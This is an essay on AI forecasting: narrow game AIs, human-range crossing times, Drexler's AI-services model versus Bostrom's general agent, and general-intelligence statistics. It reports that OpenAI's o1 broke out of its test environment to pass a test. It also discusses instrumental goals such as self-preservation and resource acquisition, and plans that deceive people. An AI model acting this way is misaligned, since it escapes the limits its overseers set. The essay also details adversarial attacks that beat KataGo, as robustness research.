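- The human range, the span between a weak human performance and the best one, is a small part of the scale of ability, so machines cross it quickly.

If all three were true, a machine that was a chess champion would be close to a general intelligence, the tasks people find hardest would be the last ones machines mastered, and very little time would pass between the first mediocre machine and the first superhuman one.

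### How machines mastered four hard tasks

Christopher Strachey's program for draughts (checkers) first ran in 1951. Arthur Samuel showed his own on television in 1956, by which time it could easily beat novices. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), a history by the research group AI Impacts, corrects IBM's claim that Robert Nealey, who lost to Samuel's program in 1962, was a former champion of Connecticut. Nealey did not win that title until 1966.

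The checkers program Chinook won the man-machine world championship in 1994. It drew six games with the reigning champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook searched through possible moves, scored the resulting positions with a formula its programmers had tuned by hand, and looked up endgames in a database of solved positions. In 2007 the same team proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

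Deep Blue used similar methods on a much larger scale to beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions per second on chips IBM designed for chess, and grandmasters helped tune its scoring formula and prepare its openings.

These methods failed at Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, because nobody could write a good formula for scoring an unfinished game. AlphaGo learned to judge positions instead. Its designers trained one neural network on records of strong human games to suggest moves, and improved it by having it play against itself. A second network estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo searched only the moves that looked promising. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one.

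AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein, which people cannot do in their heads. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and scientists used to spend months or years measuring one shape in a laboratory. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 measured shapes. AlphaFold also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because places on the chain that tend to change together are probably close once the chain has folded. In a 2020 contest that used unpublished shapes, many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

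People can do these tasks only by applying their general intelligence, through years of study or, for proteins, through scientific research, but none of the four machines had general intelligence.

### What carried over to other tasks

Chinook and Deep Blue looked ahead in much the same way, so that technique carried over between games, but their knowledge did not. Deep Blue could not have played draughts. AlphaFold owed little to AlphaGo's methods. Its network relied on attention, which researchers first developed for machine translation.

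AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, is the best reason to think that something important may carry over from one task to another. It started with only the rules of a game and learned by playing against itself. The same procedure produced programs that beat the strongest existing ones at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Nobody had to collect records of human play or write a scoring formula for each game.

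However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess had no skill at Go. Only the engineers' training method carried over from one game to another. That method needs exact rules, a quick way to play millions of practice games, and a result that a computer can check. Simon's executive has none of these when drafting a sick-leave policy.

Researchers have since stretched the method further than its critics might have expected. DeepMind's MuZero learned board games and video games without starting from the rules. AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's style of training with a language model and applied it to mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. In 2024, together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero was therefore good evidence that machines would master many more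 tasks with checkable results, but it left open how they would learn the others. (The engineer Eric Drexler drew a different lesson from narrow systems, which was that advanced AI might consist of many of them.)

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs

Programs built on AlphaGo's methods are far stronger than any person at ordinary Go. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat one of them, KataGo, almost every time (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). KataGo was the strongest program available to the public.

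An opponent, called an adversary, learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could look up what KataGo's network would do in any position but could not read the network's internal numbers. It practised first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

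The researchers then trained a second adversary to beat the Go program KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by completely surrounding it. The new adversary got KataGo to build a group in the shape of a ring, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on an expensive home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

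This adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from its games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He could win even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

Without any further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against a program called Leela Zero and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo. Wang argued that even 3.5% reveals a flaw. Go ratings convert a gap in points into an expected score. The best human player then had 3,828 points, and somebody with 3,245 would be among the top 250 in the world and would expect to score:

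1 ÷ (1 + 10^(583 ÷ 400)) ≈ 3.4%

The adversarial program wins 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, which is stronger than any person. Anyone who did that by ordinary play should be at least a top professional, but Wang, who describes himself as a weak amateur, could beat the program.

KataGo's developers began a repair in December 2022, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three approaches.

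| Repair | Result against the old attack | Result against a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Start a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions | The old adversary won 0 of 50 games | One adversary won 47% of games against a 2023 version, and another won 56% against a 2024 version |
| Alternate nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it | The repaired program lost a low single-digit percentage of games | An adversary won 81% of games, after less than 5% of the computation used to train the repaired program |
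| Replace KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type behind language models | The ring attack still worked | The ring attack still worked |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The 81% comes from games in which the repaired program examined 512 positions per move, and that adversary won less often when the program searched more. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents another design, which combines the two types of network and reduced the average probability of falling for the ring attack from 70% to 24%. The paper leaves tests with other attacks to future work.

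Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem. A comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go* explains how this could happen. Rings are rare in games between two copies of the same program, so the network trains on too few of them to learn how to judge them. The method it learns for judging groups works in nearly every game it plays but fails on rings, which amateurs handle easily.

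KataGo plays better than human experts on average but lacks a concept they have. This fits poorly with an argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) that AI systems should develop roughly the same mental representations as experts, because those representations are close to the best solution.

Amateurs avoid the ring trap without special training, yet KataGo falls into it, so average strength is a poor guide to which ideas a program has learned. These games don't show that people have no such blind spots, because nobody can freeze a human champion and play millions of practice games against him. Anyone who could might find strange weaknesses in him too. A person would also learn from the first few defeats, while the frozen program repeats its mistake. KataGo's record is good evidence about its next ordinary game but very weak evidence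 about a game in which the opponent is looking for a flaw. A forecaster should expect machines to take longer to replace people in work such as fraud detection, where somebody is trying to make them fail.

### Performance, competence and first steps

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Brooks described how people mistakenly infer broad competence from a machine's performance at a single task. This inference usually works with people because we have learned which human abilities go together. If someone tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume they also know what shape a Frisbee is and whether a person could eat one. The programs that could label such photographs in 2017 could not answer those questions.

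Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found the same mistake in the names of tests. Programs had outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension" and "language understanding", and headlines said that computers were getting better at reading than humans. But the tests covered only limited versions of these skills, and programs could often score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

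Mitchell's main complaint about forecasts is that they commit what Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. People see a machine do one impressive thing and call it a first step towards general intelligence, as if the two lay on one continuous path. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell's examples were claims that journalists and companies had made about Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and GPT-3.

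The first two examples, Deep Blue and Watson, have held up well. Deep Blue did not lead to a general system, and in 2022 IBM sold much of the health business it had built around the Watson name. GPT-3 is different, because today's general-purpose models descend directly from it. These models can also answer Brooks's questions about Frisbees, including when shown the photograph.

GPT-3's designers trained it for a single task, predicting the next word of a text, which in 2015 would have looked as narrow as chess. It could nevertheless translate, summarise and do some arithmetic without separate training for each, so one could argue that it was never narrow and that its success does not support the claims about Deep Blue. Predicting text well requires some knowledge of nearly everything people write about, while winning at chess requires only knowledge of chess. A forecaster therefore has to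 ask what a machine must learn to do a task well, rather than how hard people find the task.

Brooks's warning still applies to general-purpose models. A model that can answer the Frisbee questions has more of the competence we would assume in a person, but its abilities may still fit together differently from ours, and its strengths can hide weaknesses we would not expect.

Machines have surpassed people at draughts, chess, Go and predicting protein structure without general intelligence, and there is no good reason to assume that they need it for other single tasks just because people do. Success at many different tasks is better evidence of general intelligence, especially if one system succeeds at all of them and its designers did not prepare it for any in particular.

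### The order in which machines master tasks

Machines reached the top level of play in draughts in 1994, chess in 1997 and Go in 2016. Each game takes a person years of study to master, and there is no agreed ranking of how hard the three are for people. Many people described the sequence as progress from easier games to harder ones, but it is unclear whether that is true of difficulty for people.

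The number of possible positions better predicts the order in which machines surpassed people at these games. Draughts has about 10²¹, chess about 10⁴⁶ and Go about 10¹⁷². Othello and shogi almost fit the pattern. Machines surpassed people at Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, in 1997, and at shogi, which has about 10⁷¹, in 2017, a year after Go. The pattern makes sense for programs that win by searching, but five games are too few to prove it, and programmers worked much harder on some games than on others.

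Even this order depended on the method. With AlphaZero's procedure, learning each of chess, shogi and Go took hours or days on a very large number of chips. The obstacle that had long delayed Go mostly disappeared once engineers stopped writing the scoring formula themselves.

How hard a task is for people is a less reliable guide to how hard it is for machines when the tasks being compared are very different. No person can predict the shape of a protein as AlphaFold does. Mitchell noted that DeepMind's researchers had called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and asked for whom it was challenging. She cited the psychologist Gary Marcus, who suggested that charades would be harder for machines because it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. Children play charades at parties, but in 2021 it was far beyond any AI, which fits the pattern of Moravec's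 paradox.

How hard people find a problem is a much better guide to machine progress within one task than across different tasks. Chess programs beat beginners before club players, and club players before masters. Language models solved school arithmetic before olympiad problems. There are exceptions, such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones in Go. A forecaster can reasonably expect a machine that fails at easy problems of some type to fail at the hard ones too, but should not use human difficulty to predict whether machines will manage law, plumbing or comedy first.

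### The "village idiot" and Einstein

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* contains the best-known claim about the width of the range of human intelligence. He wrote that we usually picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He instead drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left, the last two almost touching, and extended it far to the right. He reasoned that the idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, so the distance between them is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". He added that a chimpanzee could not tell them apart. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right.

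The essay is about how much room there is for intelligence above Einstein's. Other people took the diagram to mean that progress would be very fast once AI reached the level of the village idiot. That conclusion also assumes that small differences in brain design correspond to small amounts of engineering work.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes that premise. A brain-dead person's brain can have nearly the same design as a healthy one, but nobody would conclude that it is easy to get from one to the other. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. People would differ in intelligence even if brains were extremely hard to improve, because every generation inherits new harmful mutations. Breaking a random part can make a machine worse, however hard it would be to make the machine better.

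People also differ widely in what they achieve. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that at many tasks the median practitioner is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best. These observations suggest a wide range of human ability, but contest scores are no better than brain parts as a measure of the work engineers have to do.

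AI Impacts looked at how long machines had taken to cross the range of human performance. Its histories include *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), and Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Another AI Impacts summary (2020) covers StarCraft, a strategy video game.

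| Task | Years from first attempt to novice level | Start of the human range | End of the human range | Years to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 4, and under 10 | Samuel's program, about 1956 | Chinook's draws with Tinsley, 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | About 0 | A program with a rating of about 800, 1957 | A program's rating passes the highest human one, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Under 19 | Better than beginners by 1987 | AlphaGo, 2017 | More than 30 |
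| StarCraft | No figure | Beginner | High professional, not superhuman | About 20 |
| Classifying photographs | More than 14 | The median of five untrained people, 2012 | The better of two trained people, 2015 | 3 |

Chess and draughts programs spent at most a few years below the human range and several decades within it, the opposite of what the diagram suggests. The record for photographs fits the diagram better, since programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to pass a trained one.

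### How the choice of novice changes the result

Researchers can change these numbers a good deal by choosing different end points. For chess, AI Impacts counted a player with a rating of 800 as a beginner. Its earlier estimate started at 1300, closer to an average player, and came to about 40 years. The top end matters too. AI Impacts did not stop at Deep Blue's victory in 1997, because winning one match does not prove that a player is stronger overall. It waited until 2006, when a program called Rybka had a rating of 2902 and Kasparov had 2851. (Those ratings come from different lists, since computers mostly play each other, so the date is less exact than it looks.)

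The problem is clearest with the photographs, where "novice" means five people whom AI Impacts happened to ask. Given five guesses at what each picture contained, they were right between 74% and 89% of the time. Their median was 81%, which a program first beat in 2012. If the weakest of the five had been the novice, the range would have started in 2011, when the best program was right 74.2% of the time. With the best of the five, it would have started in 2014. So programs took between one and four years to cross the human range, depending on which of the five counts as typical.

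For some tasks, nobody can tell when machines passed average people, because researchers tested the programs only against experts. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found this gap when it set out to measure how long machines took to pass average people and then the best.

Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) shows that the same progress can look gradual or sudden depending on when an observer starts watching. Go programs took about twenty years to go from losing to children to beating the world's best player, but they went from never having won a game against a professional to beating Lee Sedol in six months. Someone who started watching only when professionals began to lose would have seen a sudden leap.

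### Calendar time and training time

All these figures measure how long a whole field took, with the computers and budgets of its day. A single system can improve much faster. AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the strongest chess program in about four hours, on roughly 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and in that time crossed a range of skill that had taken the field 49 years.

The relevant figure depends on the forecast. The figure for the whole field is more useful for forecasting how much warning society will get, because each improved system usually builds on earlier, weaker ones that people have already seen. AlphaZero's figure is more useful for judging whether one training run could produce a superhuman system before anyone notices. Sotala found no useful lower limit on how long an AI would take to become superhuman, and thought days or weeks were still plausible. AlphaZero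 supports this for tasks where a machine can generate its own practice. In most other tasks, the machine has to wait for data or experimental results.

### Recent crossings

General-purpose models have crossed parts of the range of human ability in a few years. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about 92% of a standard set of arithmetic word problems, all of which a bright schoolchild should be able to solve. Two years later, in July 2025, models achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though several students outscored them with full marks.

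The scores that Morris and colleagues published in 2026 include another case of AI passing the human average, this time on visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below that average, but the mean and spread they give for its successor imply a score about 0.47 standard deviations above the average. Google released both models in 2025.

In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance from the village idiot to Einstein. He thought models had arguably reached the lower level only in 2024, but he pointed out that the time involved was about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that the human range is small compared with everything that came before it, but it does not support the expectation that AI would cross that range in weeks or months.

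It is also hard to say when a general-purpose model enters or leaves the human range, because the diagram puts all intelligence on one line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that talk of exponential growth in intelligence depends on ranking all intelligences in a single order. A model with uneven abilities can be ahead of Einstein at one task and behind the village idiot at another, so it enters and leaves the human range at different times for different tasks.

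The assumption that machines cross the range of human ability quickly is wrong for board games, which took decades, and roughly right for photographs and olympiad mathematics, which took a few years. The faster cases are more recent and had far more money and computation behind them, so they are probably the better guide to any skill that large companies now want to automate. But people noticed these cases because progress was fast. For a skill that nobody has singled out in this way, the record is consistent with anything from two years to several decades.

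## A single human-like mind or many task systems

Most forecasters who wrote about superintelligence imagined one machine with general intelligence and goals of its own, rather than a larger collection of programs like Deep Blue and AlphaFold. Drexler thought they had based this machine on people, and that the AI systems engineers were already building were better evidence of the form advanced AI would take. The form also affects how suddenly AI takes over work. The change will probably be gradual if engineers have to build a separate system for each task, but one system that can learn every task could take over most work at about the same time.

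### Why Bostrom expected a general agent

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known statement of the older view. Bostrom thought the success of chess programs showed little about general intelligence, because their methods were too specialised.

Bostrom also considered whether ordinary software could take over so many tasks that nobody would need general intelligence. He thought this was infeasible because a modern economy contains too many kinds of work. Even if programmers could write software for all of them, some of the tasks would change before they finished. Software that learned new tasks by itself would be far more useful, but it would have to learn, reason and plan across many fields, which is what he meant by general intelligence. It could also learn to program, so it might improve itself and set off the intelligence explosion that Good described.

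Bostrom had a separate reason to expect such a system to behave like an agent, meaning something that chooses actions to reach a goal. Programmers who don't know how to solve a problem can specify what counts as a solution and have software search for one. A powerful search may find a plan they never considered and would not have wanted. Many different goals also call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources.

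These arguments do not assume that the machine will resemble a person, and Bostrom warned against that assumption. He also allowed that a superintelligence might be a well-organised collection of lesser intellects. He thought a single system could dominate if the first project advanced beyond human level much faster than its rivals could follow.

### The human decision maker in the model

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that Bostrom's warning did not go far enough. Researchers usually modelled advanced AI as a rational agent, which picks the action it expects to best serve its goal. This model began as an idealised human decision maker. Researchers had removed human values and limitations from it but kept the idea of a mind that makes the decisions.

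Drexler found that five further assumptions often came with the model: that the system exists as an individual, learns from its own experience, develops by modifying itself, exists continuously, and pursues goals in the world. All five describe animals, but engineers need not build any of them into an AI system. A translation program starts when somebody submits a text and stops once it returns the translation. It might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate superbly, but it would not need plans for anything else.

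Drexler defined a service as a task that a system performs for a client. Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, explained that a service delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time. These limits are Drexler's answer to the worry about intermediate steps. He recalled Minsky's example, from about 1990, of a machine whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess, which gives it a reason to turn everything it can reach into chess-playing machinery. But a program with two seconds to choose a move gains nothing by acquiring resources and loses time by considering it. In Drexler's view, training a system harder on a bounded task should therefore remove plans to acquire resources.

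Drexler's better argument against the rational-agent model is that the AI systems of 2019 did not fit it. The model's human origin does not show that it is wrong, since engineers could build a machine that fits it.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) gives more weight to the human case. It argues that our only example of general intelligence is a species of individuals who pursue open-ended goals, so it makes sense to expect human-level AI to be similar. The human example is weak evidence by the likelihood rule. Evolution favours animals that feed and protect themselves, so people would have goals of their own whether or not general intelligence requires them. The example would count for more if engineers produced AI by a process similar to evolution. Scott Alexander raised this possibility in his *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's report, suggesting that designers who train systems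 to succeed in simulated worlds might get agents sooner than services, perhaps without noticing.

### Learning and competence

Good and Bostrom defined superintelligence by what a machine can do. Drexler pointed out that we call a child intelligent because she learns quickly and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. Learning and competence are so closely connected in people that we rarely need to distinguish them. But if a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems and we would still call her intelligent.

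Engineers routinely separate learning a task from performing it by training a system, then releasing a fixed copy that does the task without learning anything more. They can also pool experience in a way that people can't. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and send their data to one development centre, the centre collects as much experience in a day as a person driving an hour a day would get in 274 years. Every car can then download the improved software.

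A forecaster should not assume that a machine will learn at a human pace, or that it must keep changing to be highly competent. If it does not change, its developers can test it thoroughly before releasing it.

Shah objected that researchers worry mostly about systems that learn or plan while people are using them. A system with fixed parameters can still do this if it has access to a memory. Language models have made this objection more important. Most keep the same parameters after release, but they can pick up a new task from a few examples in a request, and many can save notes for later use. So a developer who tests a fixed model does not necessarily learn how it will behave after a week of work.

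### AI research as a service

Drexler's account of how services could reach superintelligence starts with a short argument:

1. Advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all human tasks, a few at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore allow people to automate and speed up AI research.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, which Drexler offered as a hypothesis that anyone who takes advanced AI seriously already accepts. He then described AI research as a set of loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, writing tests, searching for better networks and designing chips, none of which requires every human ability. By 2017, researchers had programs that found better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define the range of options to search.

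As machines take over more of these jobs, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. Drexler thought this could lead to an intelligence explosion without any machine that rewrites itself. (Alexander's review gives a different impression, since it describes the full automation of AI research as a strange project that would be nobody's first choice.)

The same research services would supply the generality that Bostrom thought required a general agent. When a client wants something no existing system can do, some services interpret the request and propose a design, and others build, test and monitor the new system. Together, the services can take on any task, including creating new services, although no single service can take on every task. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services.

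In comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked what would stop somebody from combining the services into a dangerous agent, or using them to design one, as soon as they were available. Drexler hoped people would have time to prepare defences before such agents arrived, but Dai saw no reason to expect that delay. He gave the example of a user who asks a planning service for a way to cure cancer. If the user skips human review and sends the plan directly to other machines, the plan could include deceiving people or even causing human extinction. The planning service would have finished its bounded task when it delivered the plan. Shah agreed that the danger could lie in the plan rather than the service, but he expected people to find it more easily there.

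Drexler conceded that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. He thought somebody would probably build general agents unless others prevented it. His disagreement with Bostrom was therefore mainly about whether services or agents would come first, and whether anybody would need the agents.

### Whether one integrated system would do better

Shah expected services to come first because systems with separate, structured parts usually take less computation to build. But he thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once people could make one. His evidence was the success of end-to-end training, in which one network learns to turn raw input into final output. In computer vision and language processing, such networks had overtaken systems with separately designed stages, and robotics seemed to be moving the same way.

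Drexler had already replied to this argument in his report. Each of those networks learned one task, or a family of similar ones, whereas a general system has to do many things that have little in common. For example, he found it implausible that rewarding a single network for success was the best way to develop both witty conversation and good driving. In 2019 nobody had evidence to settle this, because Shah's examples showed only that integration helps within a task.

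Alexander explained Drexler's side with an analogy. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines, and each is better at its job than any person. Similarly, nobody had a reason to write one program that both translates and plays Go. The analogy is weaker for knowledge than for muscles, because a program that translates contracts benefits from knowing some law, while a crane gains nothing from a car's speed. Alexander doubted that narrow training could prepare a system for tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. For these, people rely on common sense, which they have probably acquired from thousands of other activities. Drexler accepted that some services would need this breadth but did not think a broad system had to have an agent's goals.

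*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* describes a dilemma for anyone who favours services because they seem safer. Powerful services are harder to make safe, but weak ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

### Why users might prefer agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued against Karnofsky's earlier proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, giving advice and leaving the action to people. Gwern's economic objection is that people slow machines down. If a person's approval takes up half the time of every trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only make the whole process twice as fast. People can also make the results worse. In chess matches between teams that paired people with computers, the human partners at first contributed a lot, but by about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided games. Users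 also generally want the result itself, such as reaching their destination when they ask for directions.

He also argued that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which tools to consult will learn more from the same resources than one that can't. An agent can also choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a system that only gives advice, provided it has enough data to learn when action helps.

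Gwern's argument is strong against Karnofsky's proposal but weaker against Drexler's, because Drexler's services include agents that perform bounded tasks, such as driving a passenger across town. Gwern gave good reasons to expect machines that act, but those reasons don't require the machines to have lasting goals. A program that chooses its own search queries is acting, for example, but it need not have any goal once it has answered the question.

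*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This counts against Drexler's expectation that training on bounded tasks would keep a system's methods within bounds. But the model was still trying to pass its test, so the example does not show that it had a goal beyond the task.

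### The cost of training for each task

Cost probably shaped the AI industry more than any other consideration, but neither Bostrom nor Drexler emphasized it. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on a broad mixture of data and then adapt to particular uses. Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early foundation model.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* explains the economics with invented numbers. Suppose that it costs $1 trillion to train a system from scratch for any one task. Alternatively, a company can spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way. For 100 tasks, the totals are:

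Separate systems: 100 × $1 trillion = $100 trillion
One general model: $999 billion + 100 × $1 billion ≈ $1.1 trillion

With separate systems, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and might take decades to reach the rest. With a general model, they could go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything. The size of this effect depends on how much it costs to adapt the model to each task. If half of the trillion dollars went to adaptation and had to be spent again for each task, 100 tasks would still cost $50.5 trillion, and progress would be nearly as gradual as in Drexler's picture.

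On this account, specialised systems would still be used because small models are cheaper to run. A company has little reason to use a model that could manage a large business if all it needs is a translation. But the specialised models would be derived from a few general ones, so a flaw in a general model could spread through much of the economy.

### What companies built

Drexler reassessed his report in 2023. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and he admitted that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had also argued that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He thought that having one model with many abilities weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents now looked easier to develop. He added that language models can easily play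 an agent with harmful plans, because they have learned from text about all kinds of people.

He nevertheless thought that his abstract model fitted the facts well. Companies were using further training and instructions to adapt general models to particular roles, and the models' generality made this easier. That is true, but it makes the services picture much harder to test. If one model in ten roles counts as ten services, almost any successful general model would seem to confirm that picture.

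More recent products combine a general model with other parts. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a fast model and a slower reasoning model, with a router that chose between them for each request. This design matched Drexler's 2023 expectation that the best language systems would use several models, although OpenAI said it planned to merge the two models into one.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is close to what Drexler meant by AI research as a service. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the models then build on the best versions. The system made one important operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced their total training time by 1%. People chose the problem and what to measure, and no model rewrote itself. This is an example of the feedback that Drexler described, though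 the gain is far from an intelligence explosion.

Teams of agents are harder to classify. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among several others, which search at the same time and report back. The system scored about 90% higher than a single agent on the company's own test, but it used roughly fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat. In a related test, Anthropic found that the amount of text used explained most of the differences in performance. Much of the advantage may therefore come from extra computation rather than the division of labour. Anthropic also thought most programming was less suitable for such teams because fewer of its parts can be done independently.

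Agents have nevertheless completed large programming projects together. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that sixteen copies of the company's model Claude had written a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The copies had no manager and picked their own next steps, though Carlini gave some special jobs, such as removing duplicated code. He also wrote the tests they used to check their progress.

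A less clearly defined job went worse. Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month in 2025, and it lost money, partly by selling goods below cost. The shop did better in a second trial, in which the company used newer models and added one agent as a manager and another that handled only custom merchandise. Anthropic found the merchandise agent useful but wrote that the manager had not been much help.

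These teams consist of many agents with different roles, as Drexler expected. But most of the agents are copies of the same general model or of closely related ones, and each could do most of the others' jobs. The teams are more like a company staffed by generalists than a set of specialized machines like the car and the crane.

### Predictions that could have failed

Several of these expectations were definite enough for later events to count against them.

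| Expectation | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Drexler: distinct systems will provide services as different as translation, theorem proving and computer hacking | Mostly wrong, since a single general-purpose model can do all three |
| Drexler: training one network is not the best way to get very different skills | Wrong for most work with text, code and images, but driverless cars still use their own systems |
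| Drexler: general agents need conceptual breakthroughs, and services do not | Doubtful, since companies built fairly general agents by giving language models tools and more training |
| Drexler: machines will speed up AI research before anyone builds a self-modifying general agent | Right so far |
| Bostrom: special-purpose software will not cover the whole economy, so systems that learn many tasks will have a great advantage | Right about the advantage |
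| Shah: a broad range of services will come first, and integrated systems will then outperform them | Wrong about the order, largely right about the performance |
| Gwern: users will prefer systems that act to systems that only advise | Right about the direction, though people still approve many of the actions |

Drexler stated some of his other claims so broadly that they are difficult to disprove. He wrote that distinct systems "will or readily could be" developed for different services, and it is hard to show that engineers could not readily have developed them. He also counted as services both task-focused agents and any system that coordinates other services smoothly enough to look like a helpful general agent, so few products could contradict his forecast.

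Bostrom's expectation about goals concerned systems far more capable than today's, so a well-behaved model in 2026 is only weak evidence against it. Better evidence would come from agents that work for weeks on bounded tasks. Drexler's argument implies that further training should make these agents less likely to seek resources or influence that the task does not require, while Bostrom's suggests that this behaviour could become more common as they get better at planning.

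## Whether abilities rise together in machines as they do in people

Companies now sell AI models that do many jobs, so forecasters want to know whether a model that improves at one task also improves at the others. If it does, a few tests are a good guide to performance on nearly all tasks, and machines should reach human level at most of them within a short period. People who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others, and researchers have recently analyzed AI models with the statistical methods that psychologists developed for people.

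### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that one score does not help predict the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that two mental tests typically correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50.

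Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for a whole table of correlations. A simpler relative, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If *k* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the best sum weights them equally and captures:

share of the variation = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

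With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.475, the first principal component accounts for about 52% of the variation in scores. Factor analysis excludes the variation specific to each test, so it gives a somewhat lower figure. Psychologists usually find that one general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes this statistical regularity, which is well established, from the claim that a single capacity causes it. Spearman thought the cause was a sort of mental energy, and later psychologists suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that no single cause is necessary. If the mind has 100 independent abilities and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25 abilities and correlate at about 0.5 (25 ÷ 50). A general factor appears, although none of the abilities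 is general. A third theory is that abilities help one another develop, as when reading enlarges a child's vocabulary, which in turn makes reading easier.

Psychologists who extract the general factor from quite different sets of tests rank people in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.95. The factor also predicts how people do at school and at work, so it is not just a product of the tests chosen. But we would expect the same results if Thomson was right, so these results are little evidence for a single cause.

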